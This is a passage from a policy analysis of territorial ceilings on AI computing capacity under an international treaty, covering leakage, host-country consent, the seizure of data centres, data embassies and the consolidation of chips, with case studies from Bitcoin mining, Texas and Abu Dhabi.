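Neither test assigns a linked system to a country, because neither text sets territorial ceilings. Suppose five countries each host 100,000 H100-equivalents that work on one run. If the whole system counts in each country, each has 500,000, and the five totals add up to 2.5 million even though only 500,000 are installed. A country could then breach its ceiling because an operator added chips in one of the other four, which its government has no power to prevent. If each site counts only in its host country, the totals are correct but the links have no effect on them. Negotiators could avoid both problems by counting the system once, against the party that runs the training, but that would be a user cap.

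## Relocation when one territory is capped

A ceiling in one country can lower the capacity there without doing much to the world's total, because companies may install their chips somewhere else. Leakage is the share of the reduction that growth elsewhere offsets:

leakage = growth elsewhere ÷ reduction in the capped territory.

Suppose a new ceiling makes country A cut its capacity from 300,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents. Over the same period, other countries add 120,000, but they would have added 50,000 anyway. The ceiling caused the other 70,000, so leakage is 70,000 ÷ 100,000, or 70 per cent, and the world has 30,000 fewer than it would have had. The least certain figure in any such estimate is the growth that would have happened anyway, because nobody can observe it. If it were 20,000 here instead of 50,000, leakage would be 100 per cent.

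### With and without a worldwide total

The effect of a territorial ceiling depends on whether the treaty also limits the world's total. The table continues the example, with a hypothetical worldwide total of 800,000 in the last two rows.

| Limits in force | Country A | Elsewhere | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Ceiling on A only | 200,000 | 770,000 | 970,000 |
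| Worldwide total only | 240,000 | 560,000 | 800,000 |
| Both | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Without a worldwide limit, the ceiling on A mainly moves capacity to other countries. If the treaty also limits the worldwide total, and companies would otherwise build more, the ceiling on A affects only which countries host the 800,000. Other countries take up all of the 40,000 that A gives up, so leakage is 100 per cent, but the worldwide total stays the same.

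If every country had a ceiling, the ceilings would add up to a worldwide limit. Relocation is therefore mainly a problem when some countries stay outside the treaty or have ceilings far above what they would otherwise build. If every chip went to a neighbouring country, a treaty meant to slow AI development would fail, but a government trying to protect its own electricity grid would still succeed.

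### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In June 2021 the Chinese government banned Bitcoin mining, in which people earn new coins by running specialised machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked where the machines were. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) covers the period before the ban, *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) covers the first months after it, and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) covers the period to January 2022. The table gives each country's percentage of the network's computing power.

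| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46.0 | 0 | 21.1 |
| United States | 16.8 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Russia | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.7 |

The network's total computing power is easier to measure than its location, because it can be estimated from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. The total fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, roughly China's share just before the ban. It then rose by 20 per cent in July and August, from 62 to about 74 per cent of its level before the ban, so growth elsewhere had replaced about a third of the loss within two months. By 21 December the total was almost back to its old level, and in February 2022 it reached a record high.

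Once the total has recovered, the formula gives leakage of 100 per cent, even if some of the machines are still in China. But the ban did not cause all of the growth elsewhere. China's share had already fallen from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, while the American share had quadrupled. Some of the machines installed in the United States in late 2021 would have gone there without the ban, so true leakage was probably below 100 per cent, though still high.

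The country shares are much less reliable. They come from a few mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their work and share the income. These pools had about 37 per cent of the network's computing power in the first update and 44 per cent in the second, according to The Block's *Latest data shows the US now leads* (2021). The pools infer a miner's location from its internet connection, and miners can disguise their location by connecting through a server in another country. In August 2021 Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9 per cent of the world's mining, although Rauchs knew of little or no evidence of growing activity in either.

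The same weakness affects the figure of zero for China. In September 2021 China's reported share jumped to 22.3 per cent. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubted that miners could have found or built hidden sites on that scale in a month. It thought many had more likely kept operating in secret, disguising their location at first and later growing confident enough to connect through Chinese servers. An official relying on the August figures would have concluded that the ban had worked completely.

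Mining has continued in China. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (South China Morning Post, 2025) puts the country's share at 14 per cent in October 2025, using a different source, Hashrate Index. *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) reports that industry contacts believed many of the machines were in the western region of Xinjiang, but the publication could not verify this.

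A new host can also reach its limits. Kazakhstan's mining capacity peaked in October 2021, before power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to stop temporarily. The government then raised taxes on mining and acted against unregistered operators.

AI computing under a treaty would probably relocate more slowly than Bitcoin mining did after China's ban. A mining machine can run alone in a shed with a modest internet connection, but chips that train a large AI model need a data centre. Bitcoin also pays out a roughly fixed number of coins a day, so when the Chinese machines stopped, machines elsewhere earned more, which encouraged expansion abroad. A shortage of AI chips would raise rental prices and have a similar but probably weaker effect. The largest difference is that no other major mining country had a ceiling, so the ban is evidence about a limit in one territory with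 no worldwide cap, not about a treaty that has both.

### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the land and electricity they used, and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, had cheaper land and no such pause. An operator there could serve customers in Singapore with almost no extra delay.

In the figures CSIS used to assess the US country caps, Malaysia's data centre capacity was projected to grow 35-fold between 2023 and 2027, with nearly half of the 2027 total suitable for the most advanced Nvidia chips. Much of Malaysia's AI capacity is in Johor, including the three sites that dominate the known overseas capacity linked to Chinese tenants.

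Leakage from Singapore probably does not explain all of this growth, because the dates do not fit well. Malaysia still had only 100 megawatts in 2023, four years after the pause began. Construction time explains part of the delay, but the boom also coincided with surging demand for AI and US restrictions on chip exports to China. CSIS expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, and the export restrictions gave the company a reason to go there that was unrelated to Singapore's land or electricity. The pause probably helped Johor become the region's main site, but calculating leakage would require knowing how much Singapore would have built without the pause.

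A treaty could give Malaysia its own ceiling, and Johor could then absorb Singapore's demand only up to that limit. But because AI training can run far from its users, demand from a capped country could move to any uncapped country with enough electricity, not only to a neighbour.

### The Texas pause of 2026

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited the projects' power and water use. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres made up about 90 per cent of the requests. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), postponed its study of how much power the first group of projects could have.

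The pause had large exemptions. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that it probably did not apply in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's area, or to sites that relied entirely on their own power plants. Texas Standard's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a pause on data center approvals* pointed out that many other data centres did not need ERCOT's approval. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that about half of the capacity planned in Texas will generate some or all of its own electricity, so the exemption for on-site power could have been very important.

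Abbott partly closed this gap on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency handles air pollution permits, which gas-fired plants need, and stormwater permits for building sites. According to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune report published by La Nación, campaigners found in October that some construction permits were still going through. The agency then shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper.

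Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a stricter moratorium. The environmental agency resumed its reviews two weeks later and has since issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to a Politico report cited in Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause on grid approvals was still in place in late November. As of early December, ERCOT was due to finish its audit on 10 December and present it to the state's utility regulator on 17 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and wants to stop approvals until the legislature passes new protections. The legislative session ends on 31 May.

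Analysts disagree widely about how much the restrictions matter. In August, BloombergNEF estimated that a pause in Texas put a fifth of the US data center pipeline at risk (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms* gives the national pipeline as 253 gigawatts, so a fifth would be about 50 gigawatts. Rystad Energy expects a new pause lasting until September 2027 to delay only about 3 gigawatts, most of which would be running by the end of 2030.

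The first figure covers announced projects that might face a delay, and many announced projects never go ahead. Rystad Energy counts only what it expects companies to build, and finds that most of it is already approved. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* reports Modo Energy figures that show how large the difference can be. Texas has 25 gigawatts under construction and 4.6 with permits, but another 90 that developers have only announced or submitted for grid studies. Rystad Energy's estimate is more useful for judging the effect on installed capacity, although it depends on the next governor leaving approved projects alone.

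There is no good evidence yet of how much capacity the pause has moved to other states. Four months is too short for new buildings to appear elsewhere, and a developer who expects the pause to end can wait. A permanent treaty ceiling would give the same developer a much stronger reason to leave. The Texas restrictions also applied to new projects rather than to chips already in use, and a company could move from Texas to Ohio without an export licence. The exemptions in the Texas restrictions are probably the more useful lesson, since a treaty that defined a territory by its public grid would miss data centres with their own power plants.

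### What draws data centres and how long a move takes

Companies choose sites mainly for electricity, quick permits, low taxes, available capital and good network connections. Texas, for example, offered plenty of land and natural gas, a deregulated power market and light state taxes. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, warns that non-democratic countries with energy, money and flexible permitting could overtake the United States, where limited power and slow permitting hold back construction. Her example is the United Arab Emirates, which plans a 5-gigawatt campus and made a deal to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Capacity that leaves a capped country is therefore likely to go where power and permits are easiest to get, which may not be where the treaty's parties want it.

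Chips can move much faster than the buildings they need. An owner can fly servers across an ocean in days, but would probably need a few more weeks to remove, reinstall and test them. Before China banned Bitcoin mining, miners there moved machines every year between Xinjiang and Sichuan, where hydroelectric power is cheap in the rainy season. Rauchs found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent during the 2020 rainy season.

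Relocating AI chips in large numbers requires a destination with enough available power. If each H100 requires about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, more than all of Malaysia's data centres had in 2023. If the receiving country has no empty building with that much power, the chips sit idle until one is available, and two idle years take up much of their useful life. Machine learning hardware has doubled in performance about every 1.9 years, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by CSIS.

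Building a new site and its power supply usually takes years. Rystad Energy forecasts that construction delays alone will push nearly a third of the American capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. Leaving a site early can also be expensive. From January 2027, Virginia will require new large users to commit for 14 years and provide security of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $210 million for the 140 megawatts in the example. According to National Law Review, draft rules in Texas would have made a developer who withdrew a large project forfeit 80 per cent of the security left after the utility's costs were paid.

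Because of these costs, a ceiling is unlikely to make companies suddenly move many installed chips. It is cheaper for a company to send its next order to another country and let the old chips wear out where they are. Leakage would then start slowly and grow as new buildings opened. If negotiators announced a ceiling several years in advance, companies would have time to build elsewhere before it took effect, and they might also rush to build at home. Rystad Energy notes that Texas developers now have a reason to apply early for stormwater permits, so that they can clear land before another pause.

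### Paying owners and hosts

Governments could also encourage owners to move chips to places where they are easier to monitor. Scher and Thiergart include centralising and tracking existing AI chips among the measures that would need to start early for governments to verify an agreement. Governments could, for example, offer small owners tax relief, or cheap space and power in a shared facility, if they moved their chips into a large monitored data centre.

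Tax relief need not cost much per owner. CSIS puts the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, 64 of them cost about $1.6 million, and relief worth a tenth of that would cost $160,000. The owner's government would lose the revenue, but every party to the treaty would benefit from easier inspection, so the parties might have to share the cost through a common fund.

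If new chips qualified for such a scheme, the government would be subsidising the growth that the treaty was meant to limit. It could restrict the relief to chips bought before a fixed date, but then it would pay some owners who had planned to move anyway. Relief in one country could attract chips from abroad and push that country towards its ceiling.

Refusing a service to owners who do not cooperate may work better than offering them money. Texas regulators surveyed 377 data centre companies about their power and water use, and only 28 replied (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). After Governor Abbott made a grid connection depend on answering, 95 per cent of the projects in the audit responded. The two groups were not identical, but the difference is large. A government could similarly offer a cheap power contract only to owners who declare their chips and keep them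 in a monitored site.

A second kind of incentive would be to pay host countries to give up capacity, with money that could come from richer parties or from those most worried about a build-up in the host's region. Suppose they pay a host $5,000 for each of 100,000 H100-equivalents, or $500 million. If leakage is 70 per cent, world capacity falls by only 30,000 H100-equivalents, so they pay almost $16,700 for each one removed. Under a binding worldwide total, the payment would not reduce world capacity unless the parties also lowered the total by the same amount.

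Such payments favour countries that have built a lot, or can plausibly threaten to. A government that expected them would have a reason to approve more data centres before talks began. An earlier baseline date would remove that reason, but it would also exclude countries that had expanded since then for ordinary commercial purposes. The host government often does not own the chips. If only the government were paid, the company that owns them would bear the loss and could use its own funds to rebuild in another country. The contract would therefore have to specify whether the owner must destroy the chips or may move them to a country with room under its ceiling.

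The third possibility is to let countries transfer headroom, the difference between a country's ceiling and what it has installed. The Adapted CFE Treaty allowed similar transfers between territorial ceilings. With AI chips, a country that wanted more data centres could buy headroom from another country. Poorer countries would earn income from ceilings they could not yet fill.

Letting countries trade unused headroom could increase the capacity that companies install. Suppose countries A and B each have a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A is full and B has installed only 20,000. If A buys 50,000 of B's headroom and uses it, the two countries' combined capacity rises from 120,000 to 170,000, although the sum of their ceilings stays at 200,000. Every government would also have a reason to negotiate for a higher ceiling than it needed, because it could sell the excess.

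A binding worldwide total would prevent the increase, but capacity could still concentrate in the countries able to pay most. To keep any one region from hosting too much, the treaty would need to limit how much headroom a country could buy, as the CFE parties limited increases in tank ceilings. B could instead lease its headroom to A for a few years and reclaim it later, but by then A would have data centres full of chips and a strong reason not to give the headroom back.

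## Host-country consent and the host's physical control

A company needs the host government's permission wherever it installs its chips, and that government then has physical control over the building. A treaty that limits capacity by location could let a country refuse foreign capacity even when it is below its ceiling, and could rely on the host to check what happens inside the building.

### The consent rule in the CFE Treaty

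The 1990 treaty barred a state from stationing forces on another party's territory without that party's agreement. In 1999 the negotiators made the rule stricter. Under the OSCE text, foreign equipment needed a basis in international law, "the explicit consent of the host State Party" or a UN Security Council resolution. The host had to consent in advance, and its consent had to remain in effect. The rule covered transit, exercises and temporary deployments as well as permanent bases.

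The host confirmed its consent in the notifications that the parties exchanged. All parties would therefore have known whether the host had agreed, according to a summary from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. A government could not then quietly claim an invitation from its neighbour. US President Clinton (1999) said in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* that the stronger rule met the interests of former Soviet states such as Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan.

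Even when the host consented, both it and the state that owned the tanks had to keep the total within the host's territorial ceiling.

The right to refuse protects a state less if the state cannot enforce it. NATO members complained that Russian forces were in Moldova without its explicit consent, and Moldova could not make them leave. Russia nevertheless ratified the 1999 agreement in December 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The host of a foreign data centre is in a much stronger position than Moldova, because no foreign soldiers guard the chips.

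### Three kinds of consent for AI

A host that accepted a foreign tank brigade knew who would use the tanks and had already agreed to inspections when it joined the treaty. An agreement on data centres might require the host to consent separately to the facility, its foreign users and inspectors.

Consent to the facility would resemble a building permit, but it would need to state a maximum capacity in H100-equivalents, because an operator could otherwise raise the building's capacity by installing newer chips.

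Consenting to users is harder because customers change. A host might approve a data centre for a French cloud company and discover two years later that a developer from a hostile state rents most of it. Approving every customer would be impractical, but the host could require approval for the largest ones or exclude customers from certain countries.

The CFE parties agreed in advance to accept inspectors. Each state had the right to conduct inspections and the duty to accept them. At a site with equipment from several states, each state acted as the inspected party for its own equipment, under FAS's *Protocol on Inspection*. An AI treaty could divide the work similarly. The host would let inspectors into the building to count the chips, and the owner's home government would make the company produce its usage records. If inspectors needed new permission for each visit, a host that earned money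 from the site could refuse.

A host that withdraws consent can have a customer cut off within minutes, but an owner needs weeks or months to remove thousands of chips and has to leave the building behind. The agreement would therefore need a much longer notice period for withdrawing consent to a facility than to a user.

### What the host can do

Before construction, a host can refuse permits, as Texas did in 2026, and it then loses only the investment. Once the data centre is running, the host has several other powers. Kazakhstan's treatment of Bitcoin miners partly illustrates them, as higher taxes, power cuts and an internet shutdown all reduced mining there.

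Cutting the power shuts down the data center once its backup generators run out of fuel. Cutting the network connection stops foreign customers from using the chips, but anyone on site still can. A host that objects to a particular user would therefore prefer to cut the connection, and one that wants the capacity for itself would keep the power on.

A tax is a weaker tool. Suppose a host charges 5 cents per kilowatt-hour on the 140 megawatts that 100,000 H100s need. At full load for a year, the owner pays:

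140,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.05 ≈ $61 million.

The chips alone cost about $2.5 billion at $25,000 each, so the yearly tax is roughly 2.4 per cent of their price. It might persuade the owner to build its next data centre elsewhere, but probably not to abandon this one.

The host can also order the operator to hand over data, including customer records or model weights. Finally, it can seize the facility. Police can do that in an afternoon, but running the data centre afterwards takes engineers who know the system, so the host may have to persuade or force the existing staff to stay.

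### What the owner and supplier keep

The owner can usually administer the machines from abroad. If it has warning, it can shut them down, erase the models and revoke passwords. It loses this control once the host disconnects the site, so a surprise seizure could leave the owner very little time to act.

Encryption protects stored data for longer, because a host that seizes the disks cannot read them if the owner keeps the keys in another country. A model is less protected while it is running, because ordinary systems have to decrypt it to run it. With help from an employee inside the data center, the host might copy the weights before anyone noticed a seizure.

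The supplier can refuse to provide spare parts and software updates. Existing software would still run, but security fixes and support for newer kinds of model would stop. The supplier's government can also forbid its companies to help the new operator or sell it more chips. This threat is serious only if the host still expects further deliveries.

### How long seized chips would stay useful

No government is known to have seized a large AI data centre, so any estimate of what would happen has to rest on indirect evidence. Chips smuggled into China are probably the best evidence, since the scale of the trade suggests that buyers expect the chips to work without the manufacturer's approval. Losing the supplier's support is therefore unlikely to disable a seized data centre immediately.

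Breakdowns would gradually reduce the capacity. For illustration, the table assumes that 10 per cent of the remaining chips fail permanently each year and that the host cannot replace them. It also compares the seized H100s with the new chips a rival could buy, using Epoch AI's estimate that hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years.

| Years after seizure | H100s still working | Performance of a new chip, in seized H100s | Seized stock, in new chips |
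|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 1.4 | 62,500 |
| 2 | 81,000 | 2.1 | 39,000 |
| 4 | 65,600 | 4.3 | 15,000 |

After four years, the seized chips would be poorly suited to competing with the leading developers. But the 65,600 still remaining could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 20 times the European Union's threshold, in 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed. If a treaty froze the development of better chips, the seized ones would also lose relative value more slowly. On these assumptions, seizure would shorten a host's breakout time for years.

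Suppliers could change this by designing chips that regularly need a new authorisation. If each authorisation lasted 30 days, a host that was refused a new one could use the chips for at most 30 more days, unless it got around the mechanism. Hosts would have good reason to resist buying such chips, because the supplier's government could then switch off the computing that their hospitals and banks use, along with any prohibited training run.

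### The US–UAE campus in Abu Dhabi

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, making it the largest outside the United States.

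At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the planned phases would hold at least:

| Part of the campus | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| First section | 200 megawatts | 143,000 |
| First phase, Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | 714,000 |
| Full plan | 5 gigawatts | 3.6 million |

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the real figures would probably be higher. Even the first section would hold nearly three times the 50,000 H100-equivalents that the Diffusion Rule allowed a middle-tier country under ordinary licences. The capacity in the full plan would roughly equal the Institute for Progress's estimate of all the capacity inside China in 2026.

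The Emirati company G42 is building the campus and will operate it with American partners. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42. He is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A senior official of the host state therefore already controls the builder, which differs somewhat from the usual picture of a host sending police into a foreign company's building.

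The two governments reserved the computing capacity for American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and for other approved cloud providers. They also agreed to work together to check customers' identities, and the UAE promised strict measures against diversion. These conditions apply to users of capacity in a particular place, but they do not confine use to Americans, since the cloud companies can serve customers elsewhere. The Commerce Department expected the campus to serve a region with nearly half the world's population. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the first phase could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models.

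A territorial ceiling would count all of this capacity against the UAE. An owner cap would count it against the companies that own the chips, and a user cap would count it against the cloud companies or their customers, depending on how negotiators defined a user.

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for advanced American technology, according to The Straits Times. The United States also controls further chip deliveries through export licences, with special terms for the UAE. The first 200 megawatts are 4 per cent of the plan, so if the UAE seized them early, it would put the other 96 per cent at risk. This deterrent would weaken as more chips were installed on the campus.

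The UAE's leverage comes mostly from electricity and money. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) calculates that the full campus would add demand equal to a quarter of the country's current consumption. State-backed bodies plan the power supply together, and companies cannot yet sign their own power purchase agreements, so a tenant would find it difficult to secure power independently of the state. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Funds from the region were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A host that is also a company's energy supplier, customer and investor can put pressure on it in many ways without physically interfering with its servers.

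The owner and the host could also come into conflict over remote access. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November 2026 that data centres had to be "secured as sovereign assets", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He wanted protection to extend to every vendor with remote access. This is a sensible precaution against hackers, but it could also weaken a foreign owner's ability to lock the host out.

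War has made the project's future less certain. Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters reported in September that officials would probably replace the single campus with a network of sites across the country, and were considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. In late October, The National still expected the first 200 megawatts to come online in 2026, but said progress on the first phase was unclear and everything beyond it existed only on paper.

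### Data embassies

A host can also promise in advance not to use its powers. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Estonia, which runs much of its government online, began to worry about losing its data in a military crisis, according to Euronews (2019). It decided to keep copies in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. The servers can run the most important public services as well as store backups, according to e-Estonia's *Data embassy*.

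Estonia and Luxembourg signed the agreement in June 2017, and Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the Luxembourg bill to approve it, includes the full text. Luxembourg rents the premises to Estonia, which owns the equipment. The premises are exempt from "search, requisition, attachment or execution". No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, although the agreement presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own. It may not censor the site's communications, and if they fail, it must give them the same priority as those of a diplomatic mission.

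According to the explanatory memorandum, the site is not legally an embassy and the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations does not apply. Its immunity comes entirely from the bilateral agreement and protects the premises, data and equipment, but gives no privileges to individuals. Either side can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg can then hand the equipment only to an Estonian representative. If negotiation fails to settle a dispute, arbitrators decide it.

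Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021. The Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* explains that Monaco, at about two square kilometres, is too small to protect its data from a natural disaster by storing a copy elsewhere on its own territory.

Data embassies show that a host may give up the right to search and seize foreign servers if it trusts their owner and gains business or prestige. Luxembourg, which hosts Estonia's data embassy, could still physically enter the server room or cut its power. To prevent this, Estonia relies on the law, its good relations with a fellow EU and NATO member, and Luxembourg's wish to be known as a safe place for data.

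The Estonian agreement forbids any use incompatible with its purpose, but Luxembourg cannot enter unannounced to check. This hardly matters for a room of government records. The same immunity for a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, however, would let the owner's government hide a prohibited training run from the host and from inspectors. An AI treaty could protect a foreign owner's data and equipment from seizure while still requiring the owner to admit inspectors, who would count the chips and check records of use without reading the models.

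### Protection and shelter

Consent matters most to small states. Without it, a powerful government could use the unused part of a neighbour's ceiling for its own companies, leaving the neighbour with the strain on its grid and the risk of attack. A consent rule lets the neighbour refuse, or accept on conditions such as a share of the computing time.

Involving the host country also gives a treaty a second authority that can check how chips are used. If a company from country A rents out chips in country B to a customer in country C, both A and B can ask who the customer is. A customer using a false identity would have to deceive both governments, and if A's government is secretly helping the customer, B may still object. The advantage is smaller when B has no specialists to examine the records, or when one company provides a large part of B's tax revenue.

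A host that can refuse consent can also ask for something in return for it. The UAE got access to advanced chips on a scale that the Diffusion Rule's ordinary country cap would not have allowed. Some of what a host asks for is fair compensation for land, power and risk. But a host could also threaten to withdraw consent once the buildings are full, when the owner has the most to lose. A long notice period like Luxembourg's 24 months would limit that threat, but it would also delay a host that had discovered a real violation.

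The more serious danger is a host that consents to everything, because the consent rule would not stop it. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with undemanding rules, and a government outside the treaty could similarly offer data centres without questions or inspectors. A 1-gigawatt site running all year would yield about $440 million from the 5-cent electricity tax, a large sum for a small country.

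Requiring consent from the owner's home government as well would help, because that government could forbid its companies to build in the host country. The treaty's parties could also refuse to supply chips to hosts that reject inspection. Both measures depend on the parties' control over chip production, since a host that shelters computing capacity needs chips as well as power and a willing tenant.

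## Concentrating computing capacity in few places or spreading it

Consolidating chips in fewer, monitored facilities makes inspection easier because inspectors have fewer sites to visit. Spreading chips out limits how much foreign-owned capacity one host country can seize and how much capacity one attack can destroy. Negotiators can get some of both benefits by dividing a small number of sites among several countries.

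### The consolidation article in the draft agreement

The most detailed plan for consolidation is Article V of the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some leading models needed in 2025. Under Article V, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would be monitored in declared facilities. Smaller groups of chips could stay anywhere, as long as owners did not link them or move them to avoid monitoring.

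Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, whereas under the AI Diffusion Rule a chip stopped counting as soon as it broke.

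The draft agreement sets no fixed limit on the number of sites, but countries would have to keep the number low enough for every site to be monitored. The agreement's technical body could order further consolidation. As a guide, inspectors should be able to travel from an airport with scheduled international flights to any site within 12 hours.

Governments could consolidate chips without taking ownership of them. The researchers would let most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are, in private hands, if their owners accepted monitoring. They would move clusters below 1,000 into larger facilities, and the clusters' owners could keep using their chips remotely. They don't consider this very burdensome, because cloud customers already use chips remotely. If the US government had to force an owner to comply, it might use eminent domain, its power to take private property for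 public purposes in return for compensation.

Monitors would start with the largest sites, reaching those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters, between 16 and 100, could take two years, well beyond the 120 days in the article. Scher and colleagues expect this delay to matter little because a few large facilities hold most of the chips. They rely on an incomplete dataset by Pilz and colleagues, so small clusters may hold more of the chips than they assume.

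### Reasons and admitted difficulties

Scher and colleagues want to bring chips together mainly because they don't trust today's chips to report their own use accurately. Until secure remote monitoring exists, inspectors have to be on site. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that sufficiently secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. Installing them would take more time, but parties might then be able to monitor chips without moving them, so consolidation could be temporary.

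The second reason is that other parties could disable consolidated chips more easily if a government broke the agreement. A government that expects a quick shutdown has less to gain from breaking it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also relies on the ease of shutdown, noting that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. The paper compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and lists consolidation in only one, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft. That count seems slightly too low, since Scher and Thiergart had already recommended physical centralisation in 2024.

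The researchers admit several difficulties. Finding a large data centre might take days, but moving chips into it could take much longer if the operator had to add power and cooling first. A phased schedule would give inspectors time to prepare, but it would also give governments time to hide chips. The draft also asks parties to keep AI chips apart from other computers so that monitors can more easily tell what the chips are doing. Many data centres mix the two, and Scher and colleagues accept that the difficulty of separating them may outweigh the benefit.

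Their most serious concern is that a government could consolidate its chips in public while keeping a secret project elsewhere. They expect consolidation to give only some assurance against this and rely on intelligence services, whistleblowers and surprise inspections for the rest. Chips in small sites are the most likely to escape consolidation because those sites are harder to detect.

### Military sites and cities

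Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because this could make verification much more difficult. A government might want to use a military base so that soldiers could guard the data centre, but inspectors may need to enter the building, count chips and install cameras, and few governments would let foreign officials do that on an active base.

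The 2025 draft may unintentionally encourage governments that want less scrutiny to move their chips to sensitive facilities, where it allows foreign inspectors less physical access and makes up for this with more automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues included this exception because armed forces and intelligence agencies might otherwise refuse to take part. A ban on large clusters at such facilities, except those already there when the agreement took effect, would close much of this loophole.

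The draft does not require data centres to be far from cities either. The researchers reason that parties could probably shut one down without much harm to people nearby, and that many data centres are already near cities. But they also say that some large sites may eventually have to move away from population centres. Allowing data centres near cities makes sense if shutting one down means switching off the power, but the distance from the nearest houses matters a great deal if it might involve missiles.

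### Vulnerability to attack

The features that help inspectors shut down a consolidated site would also help an enemy destroy it, and a rival might have a strong motive to do so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that some AI developments could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They describe how the threat of sabotage could deter a state from seeking dominance through AI, but say they are not advocating attacks. In response, the blogger thezvi agrees about the motive in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, writing that the approach of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, threatens the power of everyone who is not developing it.

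The Iranian strikes of 1 March 2026 on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf are the best evidence of what an attack can do. According to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* (Tom's Hardware), they were the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones, each with its own power, cooling and network, so that if one fails the other two can take over. The drones put two of the three out of service, and several large banks, a payments firm and a delivery company reported disruption.

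The distance between sites made a large difference. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that Amazon has 39 regions around the world, and that the zones within a region are at most 100 kilometres apart. Separate buildings in one region were not enough to withstand a coordinated attack, but the disruption stayed local, unlike some earlier Amazon software failures that caused outages worldwide.

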